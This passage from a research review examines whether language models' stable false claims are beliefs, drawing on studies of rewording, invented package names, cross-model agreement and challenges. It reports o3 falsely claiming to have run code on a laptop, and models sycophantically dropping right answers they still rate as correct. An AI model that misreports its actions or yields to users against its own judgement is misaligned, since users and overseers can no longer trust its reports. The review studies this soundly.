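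A change of wording can also turn a right answer into a confident wrong one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started from questions that a model answered correctly in all six tries, one greedy and five at temperature 0.5. They then added text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and looked for wrong answers given with high certainty. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, or by semantic entropy.

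Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally answers that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the child's message, it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero. Mistral-7B-Instruct named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of one of the Harry Potter books, with a probability of 0.99, although it could name Scholastic without the message. To someone who only resampled these prompts, the answers would look like firm beliefs.

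*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, used a wider range of prompts, including plain requests for accuracy. Under the new prompts, models gave wrong answers to between 3 and 14 percent of the questions they had reliably answered correctly. Of these errors, 9 to 43 percent were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

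The researchers tested whether the model still had the right answer available by shifting its internal activations in a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on questions whose answers the model had known, but only 5 to 7 percent on questions it had never got right. Most errors of both kinds remained, but the difference in correction rates supports the distinction between having an answer and lacking one.

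Simhi and colleagues found that the questions on which a model was certain and wrong overlapped across different kinds of prompt more than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, an average of 41 percent of the questions that produced a certain error under either of two kinds of prompt did so under both, compared with 14 percent for random selections of the model's errors. Most of these questions therefore produced a certain error under only one kind of prompt. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

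Some of these errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Two of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* look acceptable. One model gave "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area, which is the standard term, but the answer key had "biodiversity". Another said that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 remake, but the key had June Lockhart from the original series. A manual check of 40 errors for *HACK* found only one answer that was essentially correct, so the problem may be small overall. It matters more among the certain errors, because a model's certainty is justified when its answer is right.

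The genuine errors fit the association account best. A strong link between Harry Potter and J.K. Rowling would explain why the model gives her name when the prompt disturbs its usual answer, and why it is so certain. The belief account fits poorly, since the model answers correctly once the extra text is removed. But this follows from the study's design, because Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer that it takes to be true, which are the cases most likely to involve belief.

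### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues kept the cases that these two studies excluded. They used questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, drawn from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. They asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints, under several instructions and five decoding settings (greedy decoding, and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, each with two cut-offs for unlikely tokens). The labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

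Each question received one of three labels. If the model answered correctly under any condition, they called the error a "semantic illusion". If it never did but expressed doubt at least once, they labelled the question as expressed uncertainty. They called the rest, which the model got wrong every time without hedging, "confabulations". Three of the instructions told the model to give only a short answer. A fourth told it to give the most likely answer but added, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The table shows the share of wrongly answered questions under each label, with and without this fourth instruction.

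| Label | Answer-only instructions | With permission to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right under some condition | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Never right, but hedged at least once | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Never right and never hedged | 0.36 | 0.04 |

When the instructions did not allow for doubt, the models were persistently and confidently wrong on 36 percent of these questions. Adding one instruction that allowed doubt cut this to 4 percent. So on roughly nine in ten of the questions that had produced persistent, confident errors, the model hedged at least once under the new instruction.

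This favours the noise account for most such errors, because a model would have reason to answer "I don't know" if it was guessing, but not if it treated its answer as a known fact. The apparent confidence came largely from instructions to give only a name or a date. Similarly, someone who has to fill in a quiz sheet may write the same wrong name each time without believing it.

The drop overstates the effect, however, because a single hedged reply under any condition changes the label. With ten paraphrases and five decoding settings, the permissive instruction gives the model 50 chances to hedge. If it hedged independently in 4 percent of replies, it would hedge at least once on 87 percent of the questions (1 − 0.96^50), close to the change Kim and colleagues found. Replies to the same question are not independent, so the true rate of hedging was probably higher. Even so, a model that usually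 admits ignorance would get the same label as one that gives the same false answer 48 times and hedges twice.

A comparison with known facts is missing. Some models hedge whenever an instruction mentions uncertainty, so they would sometimes say "I don't know" even to questions they can answer. If the permissive instruction led a model to hedge in 30 percent of its replies to questions it persistently gets wrong, but in only 1 percent of its replies to questions it gets right, the case that it was guessing would be strong. If the two rates were similar, the hedging would be better evidence of the instruction's effect than of doubt about the claim. Developers can also train models to admit ignorance more often, which would change the size of the drop.

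The top row of the table may include stable fabrications. One right answer is enough to place a question there, and with so many attempts, a model that is guessing will sometimes be right by chance. For the median question in this row, only 13 percent of the 30 paraphrases (Llama) or 17 percent (Gemma) produced the right answer. If most of the other paraphrases produced the same false claim, that claim would be a stable fabrication in the ordinary sense, even though the question is labeled as one where the model can reach the right answer.

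The 4 percent of questions on which the models never hedged are the best candidates for belief. Detectors based on uncertainty missed about 50 percent of them, compared with 34 percent of the larger group under the answer-only instructions, though both figures varied widely from one detector to another.

Even on these questions, the wrong answers may differ. Across conditions, the Llama model's replies had identical text only 34 percent of the time, while their labels agreed 85 percent of the time. Some of the differences will be in phrasing alone, but others may be different claims. A search for false beliefs should therefore start with the questions on which the model never hedged and keep only those whose wrong answers mean the same thing under every paraphrase.

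## Whether different models repeat the same falsehoods

Resampling and rewording show only how one model behaves. If separately trained models also make the same false claim, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training text. Invented package names are a good way to test for this because it is easy to check whether two models wrote the same name.

### Repetition within a model and between models

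Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, re-ran 500 prompts ten times each. About 82 percent of the invented package names came back either every time or never, about 3 percent came back once, and 15 percent came back between two and nine times. If every name had a 50 percent chance of appearing in each run, only about one in a thousand would come back all ten times, and equally few would never come back. So the invented names seem to be a mixture of one-off guesses and names that the model strongly favours for that prompt.

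Of the distinct names that 16 models invented, 81 percent came from only one model, even though the group included several versions of GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek. This doesn't show that the names a model repeated every time also came from only one model, because those names may be over-represented among the 19 percent that several models invented.

Churilov gave the same set of about 40,000 prompts to five newer models, and together they invented 2,282 distinct package names. All five models invented 104 of the same names. These are only 4.6 percent of the distinct names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of nonexistent packages, or 42 percent. Each shared name appeared 26 times on average, while the others averaged fewer than two appearances. A name that all five models invented must appear at least five times, which explains part of the gap, but 26 is well above that minimum.

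Churilov also compared the models in pairs using Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest similarity, 0.34, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. The average was 0.22, which for two lists of equal length means that about 36 percent of the invented names on each list are also on the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.18 even though Anthropic developed both, so models from the same developer do not necessarily invent the same names.

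Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found more overlap in code written in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. But the overlap was greatest for the names of real modules, which are sections of an existing library. Many of the supposedly invented crates were modules, such as "thread" in Rust's standard library, that the models' code treated as separate packages. Of these module names, 55 percent appeared in more than one model's code, and the average Jaccard similarity was 0.44. For the remaining names, the figures were 25 percent and 0.16.

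Some of this overlap may come from how the researchers extracted the names. Their program treated whatever stood before a double colon as a possible crate. Five of the ten most frequent names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet, which suggests the program misread tab characters. Another example, "myenum", is probably a type that a model defined in its own code. Many models use HashSet because it suits the task, so such extraction errors would tend to inflate the overlap.

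### Falling for the same request and giving the same wrong answer

Different models repeat the same falsehood much more often when the prompt supplies it. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests, most of which are impossible to fulfil or name something that doesn't exist. One is for help using "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, invented configuration options and added a security tip.

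Across the whole benchmark, 33 requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and 11 of those fooled all 17. Individual models were fooled by 23 to 90 percent of requests. If each model fell for requests at its own rate, independently of the others, we would expect about 0.05 requests to fool at least 16 models. So some requests are far more misleading than others, and the same ones mislead very different models.

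This is weak evidence of a shared false belief, because Dasu and colleagues made up the package names. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether answers were stable, since each model answered each request only once, nearly always at temperature 0. The models often seemed to accept the premise because the request sounded routine. They gave ungrounded answers to 64 percent of requests framed as work on internal documentation, compared with 43 percent of those framed as coming from someone learning the language, though each request had only one framing, so the two groups contained different tasks. In about a fifth of the ungrounded answers, the model warned that something in the request might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway.

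Tan and colleagues used a much stricter measure on ordinary science and trivia questions. They found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent.

A low figure is unsurprising here because the questions contain no planted falsehood, and because the Llama model is five times as large and so probably knows some of the answers that the Qwen model lacks. The test also misses some shared errors. If Llama gave each shared wrong answer with 95 percent probability per sample, those answers would pass the test only 46 percent of the time, and the real overlap would be about 21 percent. Even 9.6 percent is probably far more than chance would produce, because most of these questions have many possible wrong answers.

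Tan and colleagues also used the differences between models to improve error detection. They had a second model read the first model's answers, trained a probe on each model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding Llama3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Much of this gain could come from the larger model's greater knowledge, but adding Llama3.2-3B, which is smaller than the Qwen model, still raised the AUROC to 0.845. This small gain suggests that the two models make partly different errors.

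| What must match | Source of the false content | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|
| Both models go along with the same unsatisfiable request | Usually the prompt | 33 of 270 requests fooled at least 16 of 17 models |
| Both models write the same absent crate name somewhere in their code | The models | More than one model produced 55% of module names and 25% of other names |
| All five models invent the same package name for any of about 40,000 prompts | The models | 104 of 2,282 names |
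| Both models give the same wrong answer to the same question in every sample | The models | 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Only the last measure requires both models to give the same wrong answer to the same question. The two measures of invented names don't depend on which prompt produced the name, so one model may have invented it for a question about images and another for a question about spreadsheets.

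### From agreement to belief

Agreement on an invented name is strong evidence that models are not each choosing at random among many equally plausible names. With 50 such names, two models would agree 2 percent of the time, and five would all agree about once in six million tries. But models that sample independently can still agree often if they favour the same name. If two models each gave one name a probability of 0.5, both would produce it a quarter of the time. We would then have to explain why they favoured the same name.

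Two models might repeat the same falsehood because they share a naming rule or because they learned the same misconception from their training data. Suppose we initially give these two explanations and independent guessing equal weight, and that the models would agree with probability 0.02 if they were guessing, 0.4 if they shared a naming rule and 0.5 if they shared a misconception. Once we see the models agree, we divide each probability by the sum, 0.92, and the weights become 0.02, 0.43 and 0.54. Guessing is now unlikely, but we have learned little about which of the other two explanations is right.

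Only the misconception resembles a stored false belief, because the model learned the false claim from text that asserts it, much as it learned that Paris is the capital of France. A model can produce a name by following a naming rule, without having stored anything about that name. Similarly, two people who have never heard the past tense of a rare verb may both add "-ed" and be wrong.

Some of the names that all five models in Churilov's study invented seem to come from a rule. Four of them belong to Ember, a JavaScript framework, and have the form "@ember/service". Code can correctly use these names to refer to parts of Ember, but Ember ships the parts inside its main package, so a command to install one separately fails. Churilov suggests that models extend a naming convention to install commands where it does not apply. In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, 8.7 percent of the invented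 Python packages had the name of a real JavaScript package, which fits the association account well.

Churilov's other suggestion would make the invented names more like misconceptions. Tutorials and posts sometimes refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules, and several developers may train their models on the same pages. Outdated knowledge, another possible source of stored falsehoods, explains very little here. Only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues checked, or 0.17 percent, belonged to packages that had once existed and later disappeared.

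A naming error can also become a misconception over time. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado found that models repeatedly recommended installing "huggingface-cli", when the correct name was "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it drew 30,000 downloads in three months. If some of those users copied the command into their own instructions, later models could learn it from human text. (From then on, a package with that name did exist, so a model that said so was no longer wrong.)

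The spelling of the 104 names doesn't show whether the models learned a misconception or constructed the names themselves. Of these names, 54 are one edit away from that of a registered package, which could reflect a rule, a common misspelling or an imperfect memory of the real name. Some of these matches are probably accidental, since PyPI, the Python registry, has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. 81 names are within two edits of a real one, but Churilov considers that measure uninformative. Searching the training text for the wrong name would be a better test. If many pages present it as a real package, a misconception is likely, and if no page contains it, the models probably constructed it.

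A lack of agreement doesn't rule out belief either, since a model, like a person, could have a false belief that no other shares. But a falsehood that only one model repeats is harder to trace to widely used training text. Post-training that turned the model's guess into a fixed answer would explain it at least as well.

### Cases from deployed assistants

The idea that a seahorse emoji exists is the best-known candidate for a misconception that models share with people. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* quotes a response in which Claude Sonnet 4 affirms that the emoji exists, produces a unicorn and then a wave, apologises, and affirms it again. Google's AI Mode answered that there is no such emoji and that many people falsely remember one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT going back and forth, while Gemini and Meta AI answered that there was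 none and also referred to the blog post on the phenomenon.

These reports show that assistants from different companies had trouble with the same question and that others got it right, but not which models had learned the misconception. AI Mode is part of a search engine, so it may have found an article about the false memory before answering. The other correct assistants may also have searched the web or had newer training data. A controlled comparison would turn off web search, fix the model versions and ask each model many times. It would also include animals that have an emoji and others that don't but plausibly could.

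Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, offers an explanation for the unicorns and waves. To write an emoji, a model has to build a hidden state close to the one for that emoji's token, and for a seahorse it combines "seahorse" with "emoji". No token matches that combination, so the last step of the computation produces a different emoji. If he is right, the model prepares to write the seahorse emoji as if it existed. But it could do the same for any animal, without having learned that the emoji is real.

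The history of the emoji doesn't settle the question either. According to Vogel's post, as quoted by duncan.dev, someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, and the proposal failed in 2018. Training text may therefore include discussion of a seahorse emoji as well as false memories of one, and either could strengthen the link between "seahorse" and "emoji".

Deployed models have also made false claims about their own actions. According to TechSpot, the nonprofit research lab Transluce documented cases in 2025 in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a 2021 MacBook Pro. The model has no laptop, but programmers often write about running code on their own machines, so it may have reproduced a familiar kind of sentence. Neil Chowdhury of Transluce has suggested that the reinforcement learning used for models like o3 may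 amplify problems that other post-training usually reduces.

A single conversation like this shows that the model made the claim once, but not how often it would repeat it or whether other models would make it too. People are also more likely to publish strange answers than ordinary ones.

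## Whether the claim survives challenge and correction

Users who doubt an answer usually just say so. We can't safely conclude whether the model believed its claim from whether it then withdraws the claim or insists on it. Developers train models to please people, so a model may drop a true answer it had good grounds for. It may also insist on a guess because the guess is already in the text it is reading.

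A more informative test is to challenge false and true answers that the model holds with equal confidence. If the model abandons the false ones more often, something other than confidence separates them from known facts, which counts against the belief account. If it abandons both equally often, it treats them alike in this respect.

### Giving way to please the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whatever the merits of their view. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right and 81 wrong. When the user replied only that the answer seemed wrong, the model gave up 71 of its right answers and corrected 12 of its wrong ones. If giving way were a sign of disbelief, the model would have disbelieved about 60 percent of its right answers.

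A model can also change its answer when challenged without changing its judgement. In another condition, the user disputed the answer and proposed a false one, and the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one 30 times. Tran measured P(True), the model's own rating of its answer, before and after each switch. It fell by 0.85 on average, so it averaged at most 0.15 afterwards, which means the model mostly rated its new answers as false.

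Larger models have the same problem. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven frontier models, comparing each conversation that contained a challenge with a copy that left it out. Challenges had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided, but in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model was certain.

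Some of this yielding may have little to do with pleasing anyone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer merely repeated in the text swayed models more than a single named speaker did. When models abandoned a right answer, they gave the new, wrong one an average probability of 0.92.

It is also easy to misread the rates in these studies. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42 to 43 percent of cases, but went from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5 to 14 percent. This doesn't show that they held their errors more firmly. A model that swaps one wrong answer for another has dropped its claim, but the second figure doesn't count it. (In a later study of eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the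 gap between the two rates narrowed with size and had closed by 7 to 8 billion parameters.)

### What a reasonable change of mind looks like

Even a perfectly rational believer should yield a little. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and an objector who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other one. If the model's answer is right, the objector disagrees with probability 0.3, and if it is wrong, with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, a credence of c should become

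new credence = 0.3c / (0.3c + 0.7(1 − c))

When an objector with a reliability of 0.7 disputes the model's answer, a credence of 0.95 falls to 0.285 / 0.320, or about 0.89, so the model should keep its answer with slightly less confidence. A credence of 0.55 falls to 0.165 / 0.480, or about 0.34, so the model should switch. In general, it should switch if its initial credence is below the objector's reliability.

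Several independent objections of this quality should persuade the believer too. Its credence falls from 0.95 to 0.89, 0.78, 0.60 and then 0.39, so the fourth objection should change the answer. Four objections from one user are much weaker evidence, and a user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer provides none.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how far models depart from this standard. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city and recorded its confidence. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had answered the question, and asked for a final choice. This adviser was fictitious, so they could set its answer and accuracy. The table shows what happened when the adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its own first answer.

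| Stated accuracy of the adviser | An ideal reasoner switches below a confidence of | Gemma switched more often than not below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice carries no information, yet it changed most of the answers that Gemma held with a confidence of 0.77 or less. The believer in the example should hold firm at a credence of 0.95, but Gemma would usually have switched. Across all levels of advice accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as far.

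*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy in similar terms, as moving towards the user's view by more than the evidence justifies. By this description, a model that abandons a stable fabrication when challenged may still have believed it, and revised the belief too readily. Comparing true and false answers matched for confidence deals with this problem, because a model that overreacts to criticism should do so about equally for both.

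### Seeing its own earlier answer

The same experiment shows why a model's insistence on an answer is weak evidence that it believes the answer. Kumaran and colleagues sometimes left the model's first answer in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, Gemma changed it 85 percent of the time when it was hidden and 39 percent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 0.21 higher than it should have been, although it had received no new information.

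Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a control task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model gave a different answer from the one displayed 74.5 percent of the time when its answer had been replaced, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was its own.

When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma switched answers about equally often whether that first answer was hidden (31.3 percent) or visible (33.2 percent). Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their own answers more often when those answers were visible.

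A model that defends an invented package name three times in one conversation may be doing so mainly because the name appears in text labeled as its own. We can reduce this effect by opening a new conversation, attributing the claim to someone else and asking whether it is true. If the model still endorses the claim when challenged, it cannot be doing so to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

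False claims can also persist through a conversation when nobody challenges them. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models that had to cite a source for each factual claim. Another model wrote the follow-up questions. For the research questions, they counted how many of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns.

| Model | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later |
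|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 3.7% |

Together, 137 of 1,860 false references came back, or about 7 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that models start building on their own earlier mistakes, which would help explain why the rate of false claims rose over the conversation in law, research and medicine. (In coding it fell, as the questions became narrower.)

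A low repetition rate doesn't show that the models had dropped the other references, because a follow-up question may not call for the same source. To interpret the 7 percent, we would need to know how often the models repeated correct references, and how many of the references in that 7 percent they would produce again in a new conversation, without the earlier text to copy from.

### Whether models correct, keep or replace a wrong answer

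In the study of conversation, "repair" means dealing with a misunderstanding or an error, for example by asking the other speaker to check what they said. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how five models respond to such requests on school-style maths problems. The user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" The answer to a solvable problem was never 36. The table shows three models' results on solvable problems, with ranges across the three challenges.

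| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers replaced by another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 72–73% | about 5–10% | about 20% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | 75–82% | about 5–10% | about 10–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 57–59% | 12–24% | 20–29% |

All three models kept their right answers more often than their wrong ones, so on average they treated the two differently. But they were probably less confident in the wrong answers from the start. A model can also fix a slip in maths by redoing the sum, but it can't fix a false fact about the world that way. The groups of wrong answers were also small. Claude, for example, got only about 50 of the 2,511 solvable problems wrong.

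The other two models were less steady. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B corrected 62 to 70 percent of its wrong answers but kept only 57 to 69 percent of its right ones. Mistral-7B depended heavily on the wording. When the user questioned its specific answer, it corrected 62 percent of its errors, but when the user suggested 36, it replaced 79 percent of them with new errors. (The published figures for these two models don't quite fit together. Lachenmaier and colleagues give DeepSeek an overall accuracy of 37 percent after the challenges, but the shares of answers it kept and corrected imply about 62 percent.)

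The unsolvable problems are closer to fabrication, because the model gives a number even though the question lacks something needed to solve it. GPT-4o kept 73 to 77 percent of these invented answers, Phi-4 kept 77 to 92 percent, and Claude kept 43 to 48 percent. Claude withdrew 34 to 46 percent and admitted that the problem had no answer when the user only expressed doubt, but it did so for only 13 percent when the user suggested 36 instead.

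An automatic classifier, which was right about three quarters of the time, found that between 42 percent (Phi-4) and 70 percent (Claude) of the invented answers mentioned the problem with the question. If a model points out that information is missing and then gives a number, it is probably not treating the number as a known fact, even if it repeats the number when challenged.

### Room to reason before answering again

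Whether a model keeps its answer when challenged also depends on how much it can write before giving a final answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write up to 96 tokens before their final answer in one condition, and up to 1,024 in another. Lee calls dropping a right answer "caving" and moving from a wrong answer to the right one "correction".

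| Model and questions | Caving, short reply | Caving, long reply | Correction, short reply | Correction, long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 8.4% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 13.0% | 12.6% | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, school science (ARC) | 3.6% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 49.6% |

Longer replies greatly increased correction and had much less effect on caving. With long replies, the model abandoned at least three times as many wrong answers as right ones in all three rows. The true ratio is higher, because the correction figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Challenges therefore help separate wrong answers from right ones to some extent, and do so much more clearly when the model has room to work through the question.

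A test on the models' hidden states supports the same conclusion. Lee trained a linear probe to distinguish wrong answers the model kept from wrong answers it corrected, then used it to predict which right answers the model would drop. With short replies, the probe did better than chance and improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone. With long replies, it did not improve on them. Dropping right answers and correcting wrong ones therefore seem to reflect a single tendency to change the answer when the model has little room to reason, but separate processes when it has more.

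Whether pushback improves a model's accuracy depends on how often the model was right initially. If a is its initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak, which is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on general knowledge with long replies, that limit is 0.432 / 0.568, or about 0.76. Its initial accuracy was 0.66, and pushback raised it by 5.7 percentage points.

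Lee's results for OLMo-2 7B suggest that a model's first reaction to a challenge is weak evidence of what it believes. When the model had to give a letter immediately after the challenge, it never changed an answer, but this may only mean that it had no room to reconsider. When it could reply at length, it abandoned 20 percent of its right answers and corrected 34 percent of its wrong ones. It opened 80 percent of these long replies with a concession such as "You're right" but still kept most of its right answers, so a concession doesn't show that the model has retracted its claim.

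Confidence only partly protected Qwen3-4B's answers. With long replies, the model dropped 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence. Lee doesn't report how often it dropped equally confident wrong answers. A rate of about 11 percent would give the belief account some support, while a rate of 40 percent would weaken it somewhat.

### Disagreement, argument and documents

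These challenges give the model different kinds of information. Bare disagreement shows at most that somebody objects. An argument gives reasons, and a document gives evidence from outside the conversation. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes abandoning a right answer without new information from correcting a wrong one after receiving relevant evidence. A believer should respond much more to relevant evidence than to an objection that adds no new information.

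Tran comes closest to testing whether stable fabrications survive a challenge. The 81 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B all stayed wrong when the user asked the model to answer again, and 67 came back in the same words. This was a weak test, because the user also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Asking again up to the tenth turn corrected only three answers. A fresh chat corrected none, which means little because Tran used greedy decoding.

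The option to abstain is more revealing. When told it could reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident, the model did so on 94 percent of the questions it kept getting wrong and 62 percent of those it kept getting right. Kim and colleagues' similar test lacked this comparison. The difference suggests that the model had more doubt about its repeated errors than about its right answers. But an instruction that makes a model abandon most of its right answers is a crude test of doubt, and the two groups of questions again differed in confidence.

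Supplying the right answer worked far better, correcting 75 to 95 percent of the 81 errors depending on the phrasing. Some of this is copying, but when Tran used an alternative name for the right answer, the model still corrected 77 percent, and only about half of those corrections repeated the supplied name exactly. The model may therefore have recognised the answer. Offering false replacements for the same errors would test this, because if the model accepted them just as often, it would not be recognising the right answers.

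Documents had a similar effect if they contained the answer. Tran inserted one sentence from each question's reference documents and tested four models on errors that had survived a re-ask. The best-matching sentence that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 percent of the errors, while the best-matching sentence without it corrected 2 to 12 percent. Sentences without the answer also made the models lose 22 to 70 percent of the right answers they had previously kept. If the models were weighing evidence, an irrelevant sentence should hardly change their answers.

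In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected errors by confidence instead. They call a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model gives it with more confidence than its average right answer. On trivia questions, when the prompt allowed Llama-3.1-8B to say "I don't know", it did so for 4 percent of its delusions and 19 percent of its other errors. Models asked to reflect also kept their delusions more often than their other errors, but the prompt showed them their previous answer, which may have made them more likely to keep it.

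Twenty retrieved passages per question reduced confident errors by 65 to 72 percent and other errors by 55 to 69 percent. Clinical delusions resist contrary evidence, so "delusion" is a poor name for errors that documents correct as readily as ordinary mistakes. This doesn't rule out belief, since evidence would also correct an ordinary false belief. Xu and colleagues do not compare the confident errors with correct answers of equal confidence, so their results show that confident errors are harder to correct by questioning the model, but not that the model treats them as facts.

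| What the user supplies | Tested on errors the model had repeated | Tested on wrong answers in general |
|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement or a request to check | Yes, by Tran, in small open models | Yes, by Lachenmaier and colleagues and by Lee |
| The right answer, without reasons | Yes, by Tran | Yes, by Tran |
| An argument against the claim | Not in these studies | Not in these studies |
| A document | Yes, by Tran, one sentence at a time | Yes, by Xu and colleagues |

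Even the errors in the middle column don't fully qualify as stable fabrications, because Tran neither resampled them at a higher temperature nor reworded the questions. The largest gap in the evidence is on whether stable fabrications survive argument. Researchers have argued with models about planted false facts, but a model may hold a planted falsehood more or less firmly than one it picked up in ordinary training. A direct test would start with fabrications that survive resampling and rewording, pair each with a true answer the model gives with equal confidence, and present equally strong arguments against both.

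## Whether the model's other judgements fit the claim

Challenging a model on a claim tests how firmly it holds the claim, but not whether it relies on the claim in its other answers and choices. The belief account, unlike the association account, requires that it does.

### One invented fact and three questions

Suppose a model says, in every sample and under every wording, that the nineteenth-century botanist Clara Venn died in Lisbon in 1871. (Venn is made up for this example.) Researchers could then ask three more questions, each in a new conversation:

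- Did Clara Venn die in Portugal?
- Was Clara Venn alive in 1880?
- A dealer has a letter that Clara Venn supposedly wrote in Vienna in 1875. Could it be genuine?

A model that believes the claim should answer yes, no and no. On the association account, the model has learned a link from a question about Venn's death to the words "Lisbon" and "1871". That link might produce the expected answer about Portugal, because Lisbon and Portugal are closely linked. It is less likely to affect the answer about the letter, because that question mentions neither her death nor Lisbon.

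Three fitting answers could also be luck. If a model without the belief gives each fitting answer half the time, it gives all three 12.5 percent of the time. If a believer gives each one 90 percent of the time, it gives all three 73 percent of the time. Three fitting answers would then multiply the odds that the model believes the claim by about six. But a cautious model might doubt every old letter that a dealer offers. Researchers should therefore ask the same questions about other botanists for whom the model makes no such claim.

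It also matters whether the model can reason before it answers. If it can, it will probably start by writing that Venn died in 1871 and then derive the rest of its answer from that. Requiring an immediate answer is a stricter test, but models may fail it even for facts they know well, so the results need to be compared with those for true facts.

In one respect, fabrications suit this test better than true facts do. A model may have learned a true fact and its consequences from separate texts. Ward and colleagues asked whether models that accept that birds have wings also accept that blackbirds do, but a model could have read about blackbirds' wings directly. The most accurate model in that experiment, Claude Instant 1.2, was also the most coherent, as we would expect if some of the coherence came from knowing each answer separately. Nobody has written that Clara Venn could not have posted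 a letter in 1875, so a model that says so has probably worked it out from the claim. (This advantage is smaller for popular misconceptions, because people also write down what follows from them.)

Researchers have planted false facts in models and asked about the consequences of those facts, as in *Believe It or Not* (2025) and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). For false claims that models make up themselves, the closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of judgement.

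### One number behind sixteen answers

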